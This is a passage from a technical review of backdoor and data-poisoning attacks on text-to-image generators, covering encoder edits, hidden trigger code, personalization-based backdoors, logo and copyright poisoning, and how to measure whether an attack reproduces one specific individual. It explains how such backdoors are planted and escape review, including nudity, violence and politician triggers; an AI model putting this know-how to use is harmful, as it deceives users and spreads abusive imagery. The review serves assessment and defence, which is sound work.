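Their own tests used Stable Diffusion 3, which has two CLIP text encoders and a much larger text encoder called T5-XXL. Besides the whole-prompt and object attacks described earlier, they tried adding a style, which was black and white, Van Gogh, pencil sketch or pixel art. This worked in 100 per cent of triggered images when they changed the two CLIP encoders.

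Actions were harder to control. The prompts described a person pointing at an animal, and the backdoor was meant to make the person hold, touch or kiss it. Altering the two CLIP encoders achieved this in 76 per cent of cases, and altering the third encoder as well brought no improvement. Chen, Jeong and colleagues suggest that the relation between two figures depends partly on the denoiser, which they had not altered.

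Their CLIP scores fit that explanation. The triggered images scored 23.19 for how well they matched the description of the target action, and the clean model, apparently given that description directly, scored 23.18. If so, the backdoor's images already matched the description about as closely as a direct prompt could make them. An attacker who works through the text encoder can't get a more accurate picture than the generator would produce from an open request.

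A small change to the model is enough to create a backdoor of this kind. Chen, Jeong and colleagues repeated the attacks with add-on modules that amounted to less than 0.2 per cent of the encoders' weights. These attacks succeeded 99 per cent of the time for whole scenes and for objects, 100 per cent for styles and 77 per cent for actions. An assessor therefore can't tell how much of the picture a backdoor controls from the size of the change.

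All these targets are still broad. The whole-scene descriptions included a cat on a table, an Atari game machine and a soldier fighting in a war. For the soldier scene, an automated system checked only whether the picture showed a soldier fighting in a war, so any soldier would pass. The object tests used a classifier for each object, so any banana or cup would pass too. The experiments show that class and style backdoors work on a generator with three encoders, but they don't show whether a named person would remain recognisable.

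### Backdoors in the model's code

All the attacks described so far change the model's weights. People who download a model often also download code, because the weights need a program that defines how to use them. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) shows that an attacker can put the backdoor in that program. The paper tests this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1.

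The added code intervenes while the text encoder is processing the prompt:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=\phi(x)+T(x)\,s.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the encoder's unfinished representation of the prompt $x$, and $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the version that the rest of the encoder receives. $T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The vector $s$ points towards the attacker's target. Briglia and colleagues obtain it by comparing the average representation of prompts that mention a concept with the average for prompts that don't.

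Without the trigger, the added term is zero, so the generator behaves exactly as before. A comparison of clean images before and after the attack, such as an FID test, would find no difference. The user's prompt remains in $\phi(x)$, so the backdoor can add something to the requested scene without replacing it. The published examples keep much of the original setting, though Briglia and colleagues don't give a preservation rate.

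The image generation experiments used two concepts, nudity and violence. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, checked whether each image contained the concept being tested. The table shows how often it answered yes for triggered prompts from two collections. COCO contains ordinary descriptions of photographs, and the MMA prompts are a cleaned-up set from an earlier attack on safety filters.

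| Generator | Nudity, COCO | Nudity, MMA | Violence, COCO | Violence, MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 19.3% | 68.0% | 27.0% | 78.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.9% | 71.9% | 52.4% | 87.5% |
| FLUX-1 | 90.5% | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.6% |

On the same COCO prompts without the trigger, every rate was below 1 per cent, so false alarms account for very little of the increase. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the backdoor produced nudity more than three times as often with the MMA prompts as with the COCO prompts, so a success rate from only one collection would mislead readers about what users might encounter.

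Briglia and colleagues write that the increases for FLUX-1 exceeded 85 percentage points across the datasets, but their table shows that nudity rose by only 61.4 points, from 13.6 to 75 per cent, on a set of 44 prompts called Ring-a-Bell. They also suggest that the richer text encoders in the newer generators may strengthen the attack. The order of the results fits this explanation, but the three generators differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoders.

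The target here is an attribute that can appear in many forms. InstructBLIP classified images only by whether they contained nudity or violence, not by who was in them. Another experiment by Briglia and colleagues involved a particular brand, BMW, but it tested systems that answer questions about photographs. The backdoor made those systems name BMW as the maker of other companies' cars, so it isn't evidence that an attacker can control which brand appears in generated pictures.

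Because the trigger detector is part of the code, further training of the weights doesn't remove it. Someone has to find and edit the code, which may be difficult. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered files for two models, one that answers questions about images and one that searches for them. Nobody raised a security concern at first. After they were warned that the files might contain a backdoor, one person found it in one model, and no one found it in the other. The group was small and the files didn't belong to image generators, but the practitioners had an easier task than most users would, since they knew which files to examine.

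## Methods that produce one particular object, person, brand or artwork

To make a generator produce something it doesn't already know by name, such as somebody's dog or a new logo, the attacker first has to teach it what that thing looks like. Personalization was designed for this kind of teaching, so that users could put their own dog on a beach or into an oil painting. Huang and colleagues showed that the same procedure can install a backdoor.

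### How personalization becomes a backdoor

The user supplies a few pictures of a particular subject, such as one dog, and a phrase to stand for it. The phrase is usually a rare marker followed by the subject's class, as in "[V] dog". After further training, a prompt with that phrase should produce the same dog in new poses and places. Huang and colleagues studied two methods, which change different parts of the generator.

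Textual Inversion adds a word to the generator's vocabulary. The text encoder has a dictionary that gives each token an embedding. Textual Inversion creates a new entry and looks for the embedding that best accounts for the pictures:

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y_v))\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the new entry, $y_v$ is a caption that contains the entry, and $v^{*}$ is the value that training settles on. The rest is the usual training loss, except that only $v$ can change. Because the denoiser's weights stay fixed, Textual Inversion can only find an input that makes the denoiser draw something very like the dog in the pictures. It can't add a detail of the dog that no input would make the denoiser draw.

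DreamBooth does the opposite. It builds the marker from tokens already in the dictionary, so that "[V]" becomes "[", "V" and "]", and changes the denoiser until that combination produces the dog. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, give its loss as

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{LDM}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,L_{\text{LDM}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{prior}}),$$

where $L_{\text{LDM}}$ is the usual loss for a latent diffusion model. The set $D_{\text{ref}}$ contains the pictures of the individual. The set $D_{\text{prior}}$ contains ordinary pictures of its class, which keep the model from forgetting what other dogs look like, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count.

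Neither method checks that the phrase fits the pictures, so an attacker can install a backdoor by pairing a phrase with unrelated pictures, such as "beautiful car" with several pictures of one Chow Chow. Textual Inversion can add "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single new word, with its own embedding that leads to the dog. The separate words "beautiful" and "car" keep their old embeddings. In the sample images, prompts that contained only one of the two words gave normal results.

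The backdoor produces one particular dog because every training picture shows that dog, in different poses and against different backgrounds. The model therefore learns to associate the trigger phrase with that dog rather than with dogs in general.

A learned marker can also transfer part of the target's appearance to other objects. When Huang and colleagues trained a model to associate the marker "[V]" alone with one particular can, "[V] can" produced that can, but "[V] car" produced cars with a similar texture. An assessor might therefore see traces of the target on other objects before seeing the target itself.

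### Huang and colleagues' experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with five targets: a backpack, a bowl, a can, a clock and a dog. They used four to six pictures of each target and paired each one with two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge". For each pair, they generated 100 images from a bare prompt, such as "A photo of a [V] car". They used CLIP to measure whether each image was closer to the target's class or to the class named in the trigger, so an image of any backpack would have counted as showing the target backpack.

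| Trigger | Success with Textual Inversion | Success with DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| "[V] car" | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.99 |
| "[V] fridge" | 1.00 for every target | 0.89 to 1.00 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict inside DreamBooth. The training should preserve the existing meaning of "car", but it must also teach the denoiser to draw a clock for "[V] car", so the denoiser sometimes draws the clock and sometimes a car. A new dictionary entry has no earlier meaning to interfere. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain why DreamBooth succeeded in only 44 per cent of images when a bowl was to replace a car and in all of them when the same bowl was to replace a fridge.

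DreamBooth also did far more damage to ordinary prompts than Textual Inversion did. Huang and colleagues prompted the altered models for backpacks, bowls, cans, clocks, dogs, cars and fridges without using a trigger. The clean model drew the right class at least 94 per cent of the time, and the models altered with Textual Inversion averaged 99 per cent or better. The DreamBooth averages ranged from 54 per cent for cans and dogs down to 6 per cent for fridges. FID, which here measured the distance from the clean model's pictures, was between about 6 and 18 for the clean model and the Textual Inversion averages, and between 66 and 95 for the DreamBooth averages.

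The pattern of failures also casts doubt on DreamBooth's success rates. In all ten DreamBooth models, the target's own class still scored at least 97 per cent. The model that was supposed to show a dog for "[V] fridge" passed every test for dogs and almost none for anything else. It probably drew the dog whatever the prompt. If so, its perfect success rate is weak evidence that the trigger worked, because the dog would have appeared without it.

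The second term in DreamBooth's loss is meant to prevent this kind of forgetting, but Huang and colleagues don't mention it in describing their attack. They conclude that DreamBooth is a poor basis for a backdoor, though some of the damage may come from how they ran it.

Another experiment varied how many of six training pictures showed the target dog, with the rest showing the trigger's ordinary class. Textual Inversion succeeded in at most 2 per cent of images when one or two pictures showed the dog, 49 to 77 per cent with three or four, and at least 98 per cent with five. The proportion matters for an attacker who can add only a few pictures to somebody else's collection. Huang and colleagues also claim that a single picture can be enough, but this experiment doesn't test that, because the one picture of the dog was mixed with five others.

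Huang and colleagues compare success rates of 99.3 per cent for their method and 69.4 per cent for BadT2I. They don't explain how they calculated the 99.3, and the ten Textual Inversion rates in their table average 99.7. The 69.4 probably comes from Zhai and colleagues, whose two object-replacement rates for BadT2I average exactly that. If so, the two figures come from different targets, prompts and classifiers, and an assessor can learn very little from the size of the gap.

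EvilEdit rewrites the denoiser's cross-attention weights, and one version takes pictures as its target instead of a phrase. In principle, the target can then be something the generator couldn't produce from its name alone. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method can install a backdoor in under a second, with a success rate of up to 100 per cent. These are best-case figures for the method as a whole, and they don't establish that picture targets work as well as phrases.

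### Real people

The targets in Huang and colleagues' experiments were everyday objects and a dog. Their argument uses a president as an example, but they never tried to produce images of the president or any other person.

They mention a particular individual's face as something that personalization can teach, but success with a backpack is weak evidence that a backdoor could reproduce a specific face. People are much better at telling faces apart than backpacks, so an error that leaves a backpack recognisable might turn a face into a stranger's. A test that checks only the class would miss this error, because any face would pass as a person.

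An attacker who wants images of a president may not need personalization, because a president is usually famous enough for the text-encoder attack that produced Rick Astley. Personalization would matter more for a private citizen, whose photographs may be easy to find.

### Brands and logos

An attack that targets a brand fixes the logo but lets the product vary, so triggered images may show different coffee cups with the same logo. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) used everyday words as triggers for three brands: "burger" for McDonald's, "coffee" for Starbucks and "drink" for Coca Cola. A user who asks for a burger still gets one, and may not notice anything wrong.

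They attacked three generators in three ways. The simplest attack inserts the brand's name after the program has split the prompt into tokens, without changing any weights. The second trains the text encoder on photographs of branded products, and the third trains the denoiser on such photographs. The experiments used test prompts from COCO and covered about 21,000 images.

The table shows how often a CLIP classifier chose the brand over the plain product or anything else and, in brackets, how often a captioning program named the brand.

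| Generator | Brand name inserted | Text encoder altered | Denoiser altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 47% (12%) | 88% (39%) | 76% (25%) |
| Kandinsky | 70% (20%) | 69% (25%) | 60% (29%) |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 88% (34%) | 71% (17%) | 67% (8%) |

The share of images with a recognisable logo is uncertain. The classifier may respond to a brand's colours or packaging when no logo is legible, and the captioning program may leave out a logo that a person would see at once, especially as Vice and colleagues limited each caption to the length of the original prompt. The backdoor also doesn't account for all such images, because the increases that Vice and colleagues report imply that the classifier already found the brands in roughly 14 to 22 per cent of images from the unmodified generators.

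The attack that inserts a brand's name did best on DeepFloyd-IF. Vice and colleagues conclude that it works there only if the generator has already learned the brand. These results with familiar logos therefore don't show that an attacker can teach a generator a new one.

Vice and colleagues also tried meaningless strings as triggers, so that typing "C47" instead of "cat" would produce McDonald's branding. The classifier found the intended brand in 87 per cent of 1,600 images from Stable Diffusion. A backdoor can insert a brand into an unrelated picture, although a user who asked for a cat would probably notice.

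In *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Jiang, He and colleagues made the phrase "electric car" produce cars with a Tesla logo. They split the backdoor between the text encoder and the denoiser, so it works only when somebody combines the two altered parts. GPT-4o detected the logo in 94 of 100 images. The clean model's sample images show unbranded cars, but they don't report how often that model produces the logo, so the size of the increase is unknown.

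Jang and colleagues provide better evidence about unfamiliar logos. They tested eight logos they had created and six real ones that SDXL couldn't draw. The attacker uses DreamBooth to teach a separate model the logo, then uses that model to blend the logo into the pictures of a training set, for example on a T-shirt or a backpack. The captions stay the same. The attacker uploads the altered dataset and never touches the model that a user later trains on it.

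The attack needs no trigger, because the captions never mention the logo and the model can't tie it to any particular word. In a preliminary test, Jang and colleagues trained SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, which the captions never mentioned. The toy then appeared in every image they generated, including one of a campfire. An attack without a trigger isn't strictly a backdoor, but Jang and colleagues also tested versions with one.

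To find the logos, the researchers used a program that looks for anything resembling a logo and compares it with reference pictures of the intended one. This tests for the specific logo more closely than checking whether an image contains "a logo". The program often mistakenly matched the yellow Hugging Face logo with other yellow circles, so the researchers added restyled versions of each logo to the reference pictures. People and GPT-4o also confirmed that logos were present in images the program had flagged.

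Without a trigger, the attack required a lot of altered data. When every training picture carried the logo, it appeared in 45 per cent of new images after training on a general collection and about 40 per cent after training on tarot cards. When a quarter of the pictures carried it, the rates fell to 10.5 and 14.25 per cent. With a trigger, the attack needed far less altered data. When the logo appeared only on backpacks, in 5 per cent of the training pictures, it showed up in 48.5 per cent of images made with the trigger "backpack". When 25 per cent of the training pictures carried it, the rate rose to 78.5 per cent.

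The logo can also spread to other models. When Jang and colleagues trained a fresh model on pictures from a poisoned one, it produced the logo.

### A copyrighted picture

An attacker can also poison training data to make a generator reproduce one existing artwork. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) imagine a copyright owner who does this to a company's generator in order to sue the company. The training data must not contain the artwork or anything too similar to it, or the company might notice.

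SilentBadDiffusion divides the target picture into about five elements, such as a character's ears or wings, and gives each a descriptive phrase. It then builds new pictures around each element and captions them with the phrase. The trigger is a prompt that joins all the phrases. Given this prompt, the model combines the elements into something close to the original, although no training picture contained all of it. The output is nearly as specific as that of a fixed-image backdoor, but the model has to reassemble the picture each time and often fails.

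Other users are unlikely to type such a trigger by chance. In the scenario that Wang, Shen and colleagues describe, the attacker types it and keeps the result as evidence.

The researchers attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 target images from a Pokémon collection and 20 made with Midjourney, a commercial generator. They counted a copy as successful if SSCD, a program for detecting copied images, gave it a similarity score above 0.5. When poisoned pictures made up 10 per cent of the training set, about 33 per cent of triggered images met that threshold for the Pokémon targets and 48 per cent for the Midjourney ones. With 15 per cent poisoned, the rates were 37 and 55 per cent.

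The Pokémon rates need some caution because an image could pass by being only slightly closer to the target than another Pokémon picture was. On average, the most similar other picture in the same collection scored 0.486 against the target.

The success rate fell quickly in larger collections. With an average of 118 poisoned pictures among 5,000 clean ones, 25 per cent of triggered images passed, compared with only 1.13 per cent among 60,000 clean pictures. That rate would be too low for most purposes, but it may be enough for this attacker, who can generate as many images as necessary and may need only one good copy.

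The title's claim that stronger models are easier to backdoor rests on tests of five versions of Stable Diffusion. The attack's success rate on the Pokémon targets rose from about 9 per cent with version 1.1 to 33 per cent with version 1.4, then slipped to 31 per cent with version 1.5. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that stronger models are better at combining several elements from one prompt, which this attack requires. The trend fits that explanation, but the five models are further-trained versions of a single design, so the results are weak evidence about generators built differently.

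### What instance control costs the attacker

An attacker who controls the training may need only a few pictures. Huang and colleagues used four to six, and say that BadT2I needs hundreds of image-text pairs to produce a class. Vice and colleagues used 250 photographs per brand, and Jiang and colleagues normally used 256 image-text pairs. An attacker who can only poison the data has to supply enough pictures to have an effect among everyone else's. SilentBadDiffusion failed completely when Wang, Shen and colleagues added six poisoned pictures to 10,000 clean ones. Its success rate was nearly 4 per cent with 36 poisoned pictures and nearly 16 per cent with 118.

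Huang and colleagues say that their backdoor takes minutes to install, but they don't report a measured time. Jiang and colleagues timed several kinds of backdoor training on one professional graphics card. Altering only the text encoder took 28 minutes, altering only the denoiser took 51, their own two-part attack took 63, and training the whole generator together took 176. *STEDiff* (2026) describes backdoor training as typically taking substantial time and memory. On a model as small as Stable Diffusion 1.4, that time appears to be about an hour for most methods. Jiang and colleagues don't separate the times by target, so their figures don't show whether an instance takes longer to plant than a class.

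The image may also omit part of what the user requested. When the attacker's target is a different kind of object from the one requested, the attack is designed to replace the requested object, so a user who asks for a beautiful car gets no car. Huang and colleagues' sample images keep the rest of the scene, including a road, a night sky and the sea. However, they measured success rates on prompts that described no scene, and they don't report how often the rest of a scene is preserved.

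Attacks that add logos can leave more of the request intact. In Vice and colleagues' tests, the classifier recognised either the plain product or its branded version in 87 to 99 per cent of triggered images. Jang and colleagues compared models trained on the original and the altered pictures. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell only from 0.314 to 0.313.

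## Testing whether the attacker controls the instance

A backdoor can have a perfect success rate without ever showing the individual the attacker chose. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 99 and 100 per cent for Textual Inversion, using CLIP to classify images into only two classes, that of the trigger (such as "car") and that of the target (such as "dog"). If the target is one particular Chow Chow, a poodle would also count as a success, so a backdoor that produced a different dog every time could score 100 per cent.

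The test also has no option for "neither". If a triggered image showed a horse, CLIP would still have to label it a car or a dog, and would probably label it a dog. Huang and colleagues describe their sample images as showing the specific can or dog used in training, which is some evidence that they controlled the instance, but a handful of samples is too few to show how often that happened.

Larger samples don't solve this problem. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) hides a backdoor in a small add-on module for Stable Diffusion, so that the phrase "cool car" produces a cat, a dog or a plane. It used 5,000 triggered images for each target, which gives a success rate a margin of error of at most about 1.4 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for 100 images. But the targets were classes, so even a precise rate would be no evidence that the attacker can choose a particular cat, dog or plane.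 *BlackMirror* (2026) also tests for a class when the target is an object, by asking a model that can examine pictures, "Does the image contain {object}?"

Asking whether the image fits the target description is enough when the attacker wants any cat, but misleading when the target sounds more specific than it is. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the targets of 30 backdoored models, including "The president giving a speech". That is close to Huang and colleagues' own example of a harmful target, yet a picture of any president, or of an invented man at a lectern, would fit it. Another target on the list, the Eiffel Tower at midnight, is a particular thing, but the generator can probably already produce it from its name.

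### Hitting the target and keeping the prompt

Lin and colleagues provide the best independent comparison of attacks that replace an object. The table gives their results on the dog-to-cat task with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used GPT-4o to score both success and preservation, and ViT, an ordinary image classifier, as a second measure of success.

| Attack | Success (GPT-4o) | Success (ViT) | Preservation rate |
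|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (Struppek and colleagues) | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% |
| Textual Inversion (Huang and colleagues) | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% |
| DreamBooth (Huang and colleagues) | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% |

The two attacks that produced a cat most reliably, Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, also lost most of the scene. Lin and colleagues used "A photo of a cat" as Rickrolling's target prompt, so the attack replaced the user's whole description, including the beach or sofa. They don't explain Textual Inversion's low preservation rate. The embedding of the new word, which the training adjusts only to reproduce the target pictures, may overpower the other words in the prompt. Huang and colleagues' success tests couldn't have revealed this loss, because their prompts described no scene.

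EvilEdit and BadT2I change how the denoiser responds to one phrase and mostly leave its response to other words unchanged. The generated image usually keeps the rest of the scene described in the prompt, but it often also keeps the dog that the attack was meant to replace.

The trade-off isn't strict, since EvilEdit did better than both DreamBooth and BadT2I on both measures. Part of the trade-off comes from how the preservation rate is measured. The checks ignore the object that the attack is supposed to replace, so a failed attack that leaves an ordinary dog on a beach can still pass all of them. A high preservation rate therefore counts in an attack's favour only if the target also appears. In an extreme case from Lin and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I produced a cat in only 8.3 per cent of triggered images, and its preservation rate rose to 92 per cent.

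Lin and colleagues don't report the share of images that both show a cat and keep everything else, which an assessor would want to know. That share can't exceed either of the two rates, so it is at most 5.5 per cent for Rickrolling, even though that attack has the highest success rate. The limit is 30.3 per cent for Textual Inversion, 40.3 for BadT2I, 51.3 for DreamBooth and 61.1 for EvilEdit.

Targets that don't compete with the user's request seem to avoid most of the conflict. When Lin and colleagues used BadT2I to make pictures black and white, it succeeded in 91.3 per cent of images, with a preservation rate of 90.7 per cent. When they used it to add a small picture in the corner, the figures were 99.6 and 89.7 per cent. The researchers suggest such targets are easier because the model doesn't have to remove anything from the scene. In this respect, replacing something the user asked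 for with a specific instance is harder than adding a logo to the picture.

The success rates also depend heavily on which model judges the images. GPT-4o detected a cat in 61.1 per cent of EvilEdit's images, but ViT detected one in only 37.1 per cent. ViT assigns each image a single label from a fixed list, so it may miss a cat that appears with other things. For BadT2I, the rates were 40.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 24.8 per cent with ViT. Zhai and colleagues had reported 65.8 per cent for replacing dogs with cats, using a classifier they trained themselves. They also used different prompts and a different version of Stable Diffusion, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

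In Lin and colleagues' other results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, success fell for all five attacks, to 83.7 per cent for Rickrolling, 52.6 for EvilEdit and 4.4 for DreamBooth. Some of the figures may be wrong, though. The success and preservation rates listed for Textual Inversion, 67.7 and 67.09 per cent, are identical to those for BadT2I's corner picture, probably because of a copying mistake. EvilEdit's preservation rate is also identical to its accuracy on clean prompts, at 76.6 per cent.

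GPT-4o accepted any cat, so none of these figures measures control over the instance. The table ranks the attacks by how well they replace one class with another. Textual Inversion and DreamBooth would have scored the same if they had produced a different cat in every picture.

### When the target is one exact image

A fixed-image backdoor is easier to test because the mean squared error directly shows whether the output is the chosen picture. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* reports the average error over 10,000 samples of triggered noise.

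Lin and colleagues repeated it for five attacks, with a cartoon cat as the target. The table includes InviBackdoor, which makes the trigger in the starting noise hard to see, and a version of VillanDiffusion with its trigger in the caption.

| Attack | Mean squared error | FID of clean images |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, trigger in the caption | 0.001 | 28.81 |
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 18.21 |
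| VillanDiffusion, trigger in the noise | 0.03 | 13.50 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 19.71 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.19 |

Some of these errors are far larger than the original papers reported. TrojDiff, for example, reported almost perfect copies of Mickey Mouse on the same set of small pictures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.07 means a typical difference of about 26 per cent of the black-to-white range, which is easily visible.

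The errors for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion are probably due mainly to the small share of training pictures that carried the trigger, which was 10 per cent in this comparison. When Lin and colleagues raised it to 30 per cent, BadDiffusion's error fell from 0.02 to 0.000026 and VillanDiffusion's from 0.03 to 0.000016. TrojDiff's error stayed at 0.07 whether the share was 10 or 90 per cent, and it didn't change with a different sampler, so it must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the implementation or in how the program scaled the pictures before comparing them.

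The sampler mattered for the other two. BadDiffusion's error rose to 0.36 with DDIM, as the theory behind VillanDiffusion predicts. VillanDiffusion's error rose to 0.14 with three faster samplers, which is more surprising because it was designed to work with many samplers. But Lin and colleagues may have planted the wrong version for those three, since the setting they list is for samplers that add fresh randomness at each step, and these add none.

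Picture size also mattered. On 256-by-256-pixel faces, the errors were 0.26 for BadDiffusion and 0.35 for VillanDiffusion, even though half of the training pictures carried the trigger. Lin and colleagues think longer training might have helped.

Very different results can also produce the same average error. In one of Chou and colleagues' tests of VillanDiffusion, a model trained without any triggered pictures had an error of 0.252 against the target, which is roughly the error to expect when the attack fails completely. On that scale, an average of 0.02 could mean that every copy is slightly wrong, or that 92 per cent are perfect and 8 per cent show something else entirely. An assessor should therefore also check what share of the images has an error below a chosen threshold.

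Pixel comparison doesn't work for an instance backdoor, because the scene changes from one picture to the next.

### How to test for the individual

A suitable test compares each triggered image with pictures of the target individual and with pictures of other members of its class. The pictures of the target should not come from the attacker's training set, because a model that merely copies a training picture would match that picture very closely. The other members should look as similar to the target as possible, because a program that can tell a Chow Chow from a greyhound may still confuse two Chow Chows.

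For objects and animals, the assessor can use a network that measures how similar two pictures are. For people, face-verification software can estimate whether two photographs show the same person. Human judges can do either job if they see the triggered image beside several candidates and don't know which one the attacker intended.

Similarity between whole pictures is a poor test of whether the attacker controls the instance, because two pictures can look alike when only the scene is the same. *BlackMirror* reports how similar a model's pictures were under an earlier detection method. A fixed-image backdoor with a cat as its target scored 0.94, compared with 0.82 for ordinary pictures. Rickrolling with a cat target scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for ordinary pictures, even though any cat would have met the attacker's goal. Its target prompt produces much the same kind of scene every time,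 which is probably enough to raise the score. Comparing only the subjects of the pictures would reduce this problem.

*Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tests more than whether the output belongs to the attacker's chosen class. It attacks generators that take a guiding picture as well as a prompt, and counts a success only if a detector finds explicit content and the image's CLIP similarity to a reference picture exceeds 0.7. This rules out explicit images that look nothing like the reference. But we would need to know how often other explicit images exceed 0.7 before treating the result as evidence of control over one particular image.

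The study by Jang and colleagues comes closest to such a test among those from 2025 and 2026, because their program looks for one specific logo. They ran it on 100 images from varied prompts and counted a similarity above 0.5 as a match. On SDXL, the highest match rates without a trigger were 45 per cent for the general collection and 39.7 per cent for the tarot cards. The trigger "backpack" raised the rate to as much as 78.5 per cent, and "4K, high quality", a phrase many users add to their prompts, raised it to 65 per cent.

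The attack also worked on other generators, though less often in most cases. Without a trigger, the rates for the two collections were 27.6 and 44.9 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 23.9 and 33.9 per cent on FLUX. Jang and colleagues warn that the generators cannot be compared directly because they differ in design and image size.

These rates could be somewhat too low, because people and GPT-4o checked only the images the program accepted. That check can reveal false matches but not missed logos. A clean model should score close to zero, because SDXL couldn't draw these logos before the attack. A logo is a much easier subject than a dog or a face, because it looks nearly the same in every picture.

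In *PersGuard*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem, but they compared a backdoored model with a clean one on both protected subjects and other members of the same class. Their backdoor is a form of protection that a company plants before releasing a generator. Anyone who later tries to personalize the model with pictures of a protected dog, for example, gets a rabbit. They used an image-comparison network called DINO to measure how closely the results resembled the replacement. For protected subjects, the similarity was 0.77 with the backdoored model and 0.21 with the clean one. For other subjects of the same class, it was 0.50 and 0.46, respectively.

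The backdoor therefore responded to particular subjects and had little effect on others of their class. This is evidence about what activates the backdoor, but it doesn't establish how specific the output is, because any rabbit was acceptable as the replacement. In a separate test in the same paper, four AI models judged whether the result and the protected picture belonged to the same category, so that test also concerned classes.

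Their figures also show why a similarity score needs a baseline. The clean model, which had no backdoor, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for similarity to the replacement, depending on the pictures involved. Huang and colleagues' method scored 0.44 for the protected subjects. This suggests partial success because the clean model scored 0.21 for the same subjects, but against a baseline of 0.46 it would suggest no effect. The 0.44 also comes from a model that had been trained further on new pictures, which may have weakened the backdoor, so it can't show how well the method works when first installed.

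*FameBias* (2024) made the names of occupations produce pictures of particular politicians. For the words "doctor" and "judge", the attack had a success rate of 100 per cent with both Barack Obama and Narendra Modi. But LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, never detected a doctor, so the attack seems to have produced its target by discarding what the user asked for. Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off with cats. In some pictures the person was looking away, and in one it was hard to tell whether the man was Modi. An assessor should count pictures without a visible face separately, because face-verification software doesn't work on them.

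For well-known people, software that matches an image to one of many identities can help to detect lookalikes. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) used a recogniser covering 2,300 celebrities, and its test subjects were people the clean generator could draw with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

The assessor should vary the prompts as well as the starting noise. A hundred images from one prompt show how reliably the attack works for that prompt, but not whether the individual stays recognisable in a crowd, at night or as an oil painting. They should then give the same triggered prompts to a clean model. If "beautiful car" normally produces cars, the matcher should accept almost none of the clean model's images.

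Prompting the clean model for the target's class in the same scenes is also useful. The share of those pictures that the matcher accepts shows how often another member of the class would pass by chance. This matters most for targets such as "a president", because a generator may often draw the same famous president without any backdoor. An attack that only produces the class could then look like control over an individual.

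### A worked example

Suppose an assessor generates 100 triggered images from a backdoor that is supposed to produce one particular dog. All 100 show a dog, so the attack success rate is 100 per cent on a class test. A matching program then compares the images with pictures of the intended dog and accepts 60 as matches.

The program makes mistakes. In earlier tests, it accepted 90 per cent of pictures that really showed the intended dog and 5 per cent of pictures that showed other dogs. Let $p$ be the instance match rate, which is the share of triggered images that show the intended dog. The accepted images include 90 per cent of the true matches and 5 per cent of the rest, so

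$$0.9p+0.05(1-p)=0.6,\qquad p=\frac{0.6-0.05}{0.9-0.05}\approx 0.65.$$

About 65 of the 100 images therefore show the right dog. The program accepted about 58 of these and rejected six or seven. It also wrongly accepted about two of the other 35.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 images. The standard error of the 60 per cent acceptance rate is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/100}$, or about 4.9 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.85, the difference between the program's two acceptance rates, gives a standard error of about 5.8 points for $p$, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 53 to 76 per cent. If the program's error rates were estimated from tests on 100 pictures of the intended dog and 100 of other dogs, the interval widens slightly, to between 52 and 77 per cent.

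The interval widens further if the images aren't independent. Suppose the assessor generates ten images from each of ten prompts, and the backdoor works better with some prompts than others. Even a mild correlation of 0.1 between images from the same prompt would widen the original interval to between about 49 and 80 per cent. The assessor would learn more from 100 images if each came from a different prompt.

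A poor choice of comparison dogs can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose the 5 per cent figure comes from dogs of many breeds, but the backdoor always draws Chow Chows, and the program accepts 40 per cent of Chow Chows that aren't the intended one. The estimate then becomes

$$p=\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.9-0.4}=0.4.$$

The same 60 accepted images now imply that only 40 per cent show the right dog, which is well outside all the earlier intervals.

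The assessor still needs to know whether those images match the rest of the prompt. If 65 of 100 images show the right dog and 65 keep the whole scene, anywhere from 30 to 65 images could do both. Scoring each image on both criteria would give the actual number.

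## Harm when a person, brand or artwork can be recognised

A high instance match rate shows that a backdoor can produce the individual the attacker chose, but not that this harms anyone. Huang and colleagues treat harm as a consequence of that ability when they compare a picture of a president with one of a "person". Whether they are right depends on which of three things about an image "specific" describes.

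### Identifiable, believable and identical

Some viewers may recognise the person, brand or artwork in the image. Viewers may also believe that the event it shows happened. The image may be identical every time the trigger appears.

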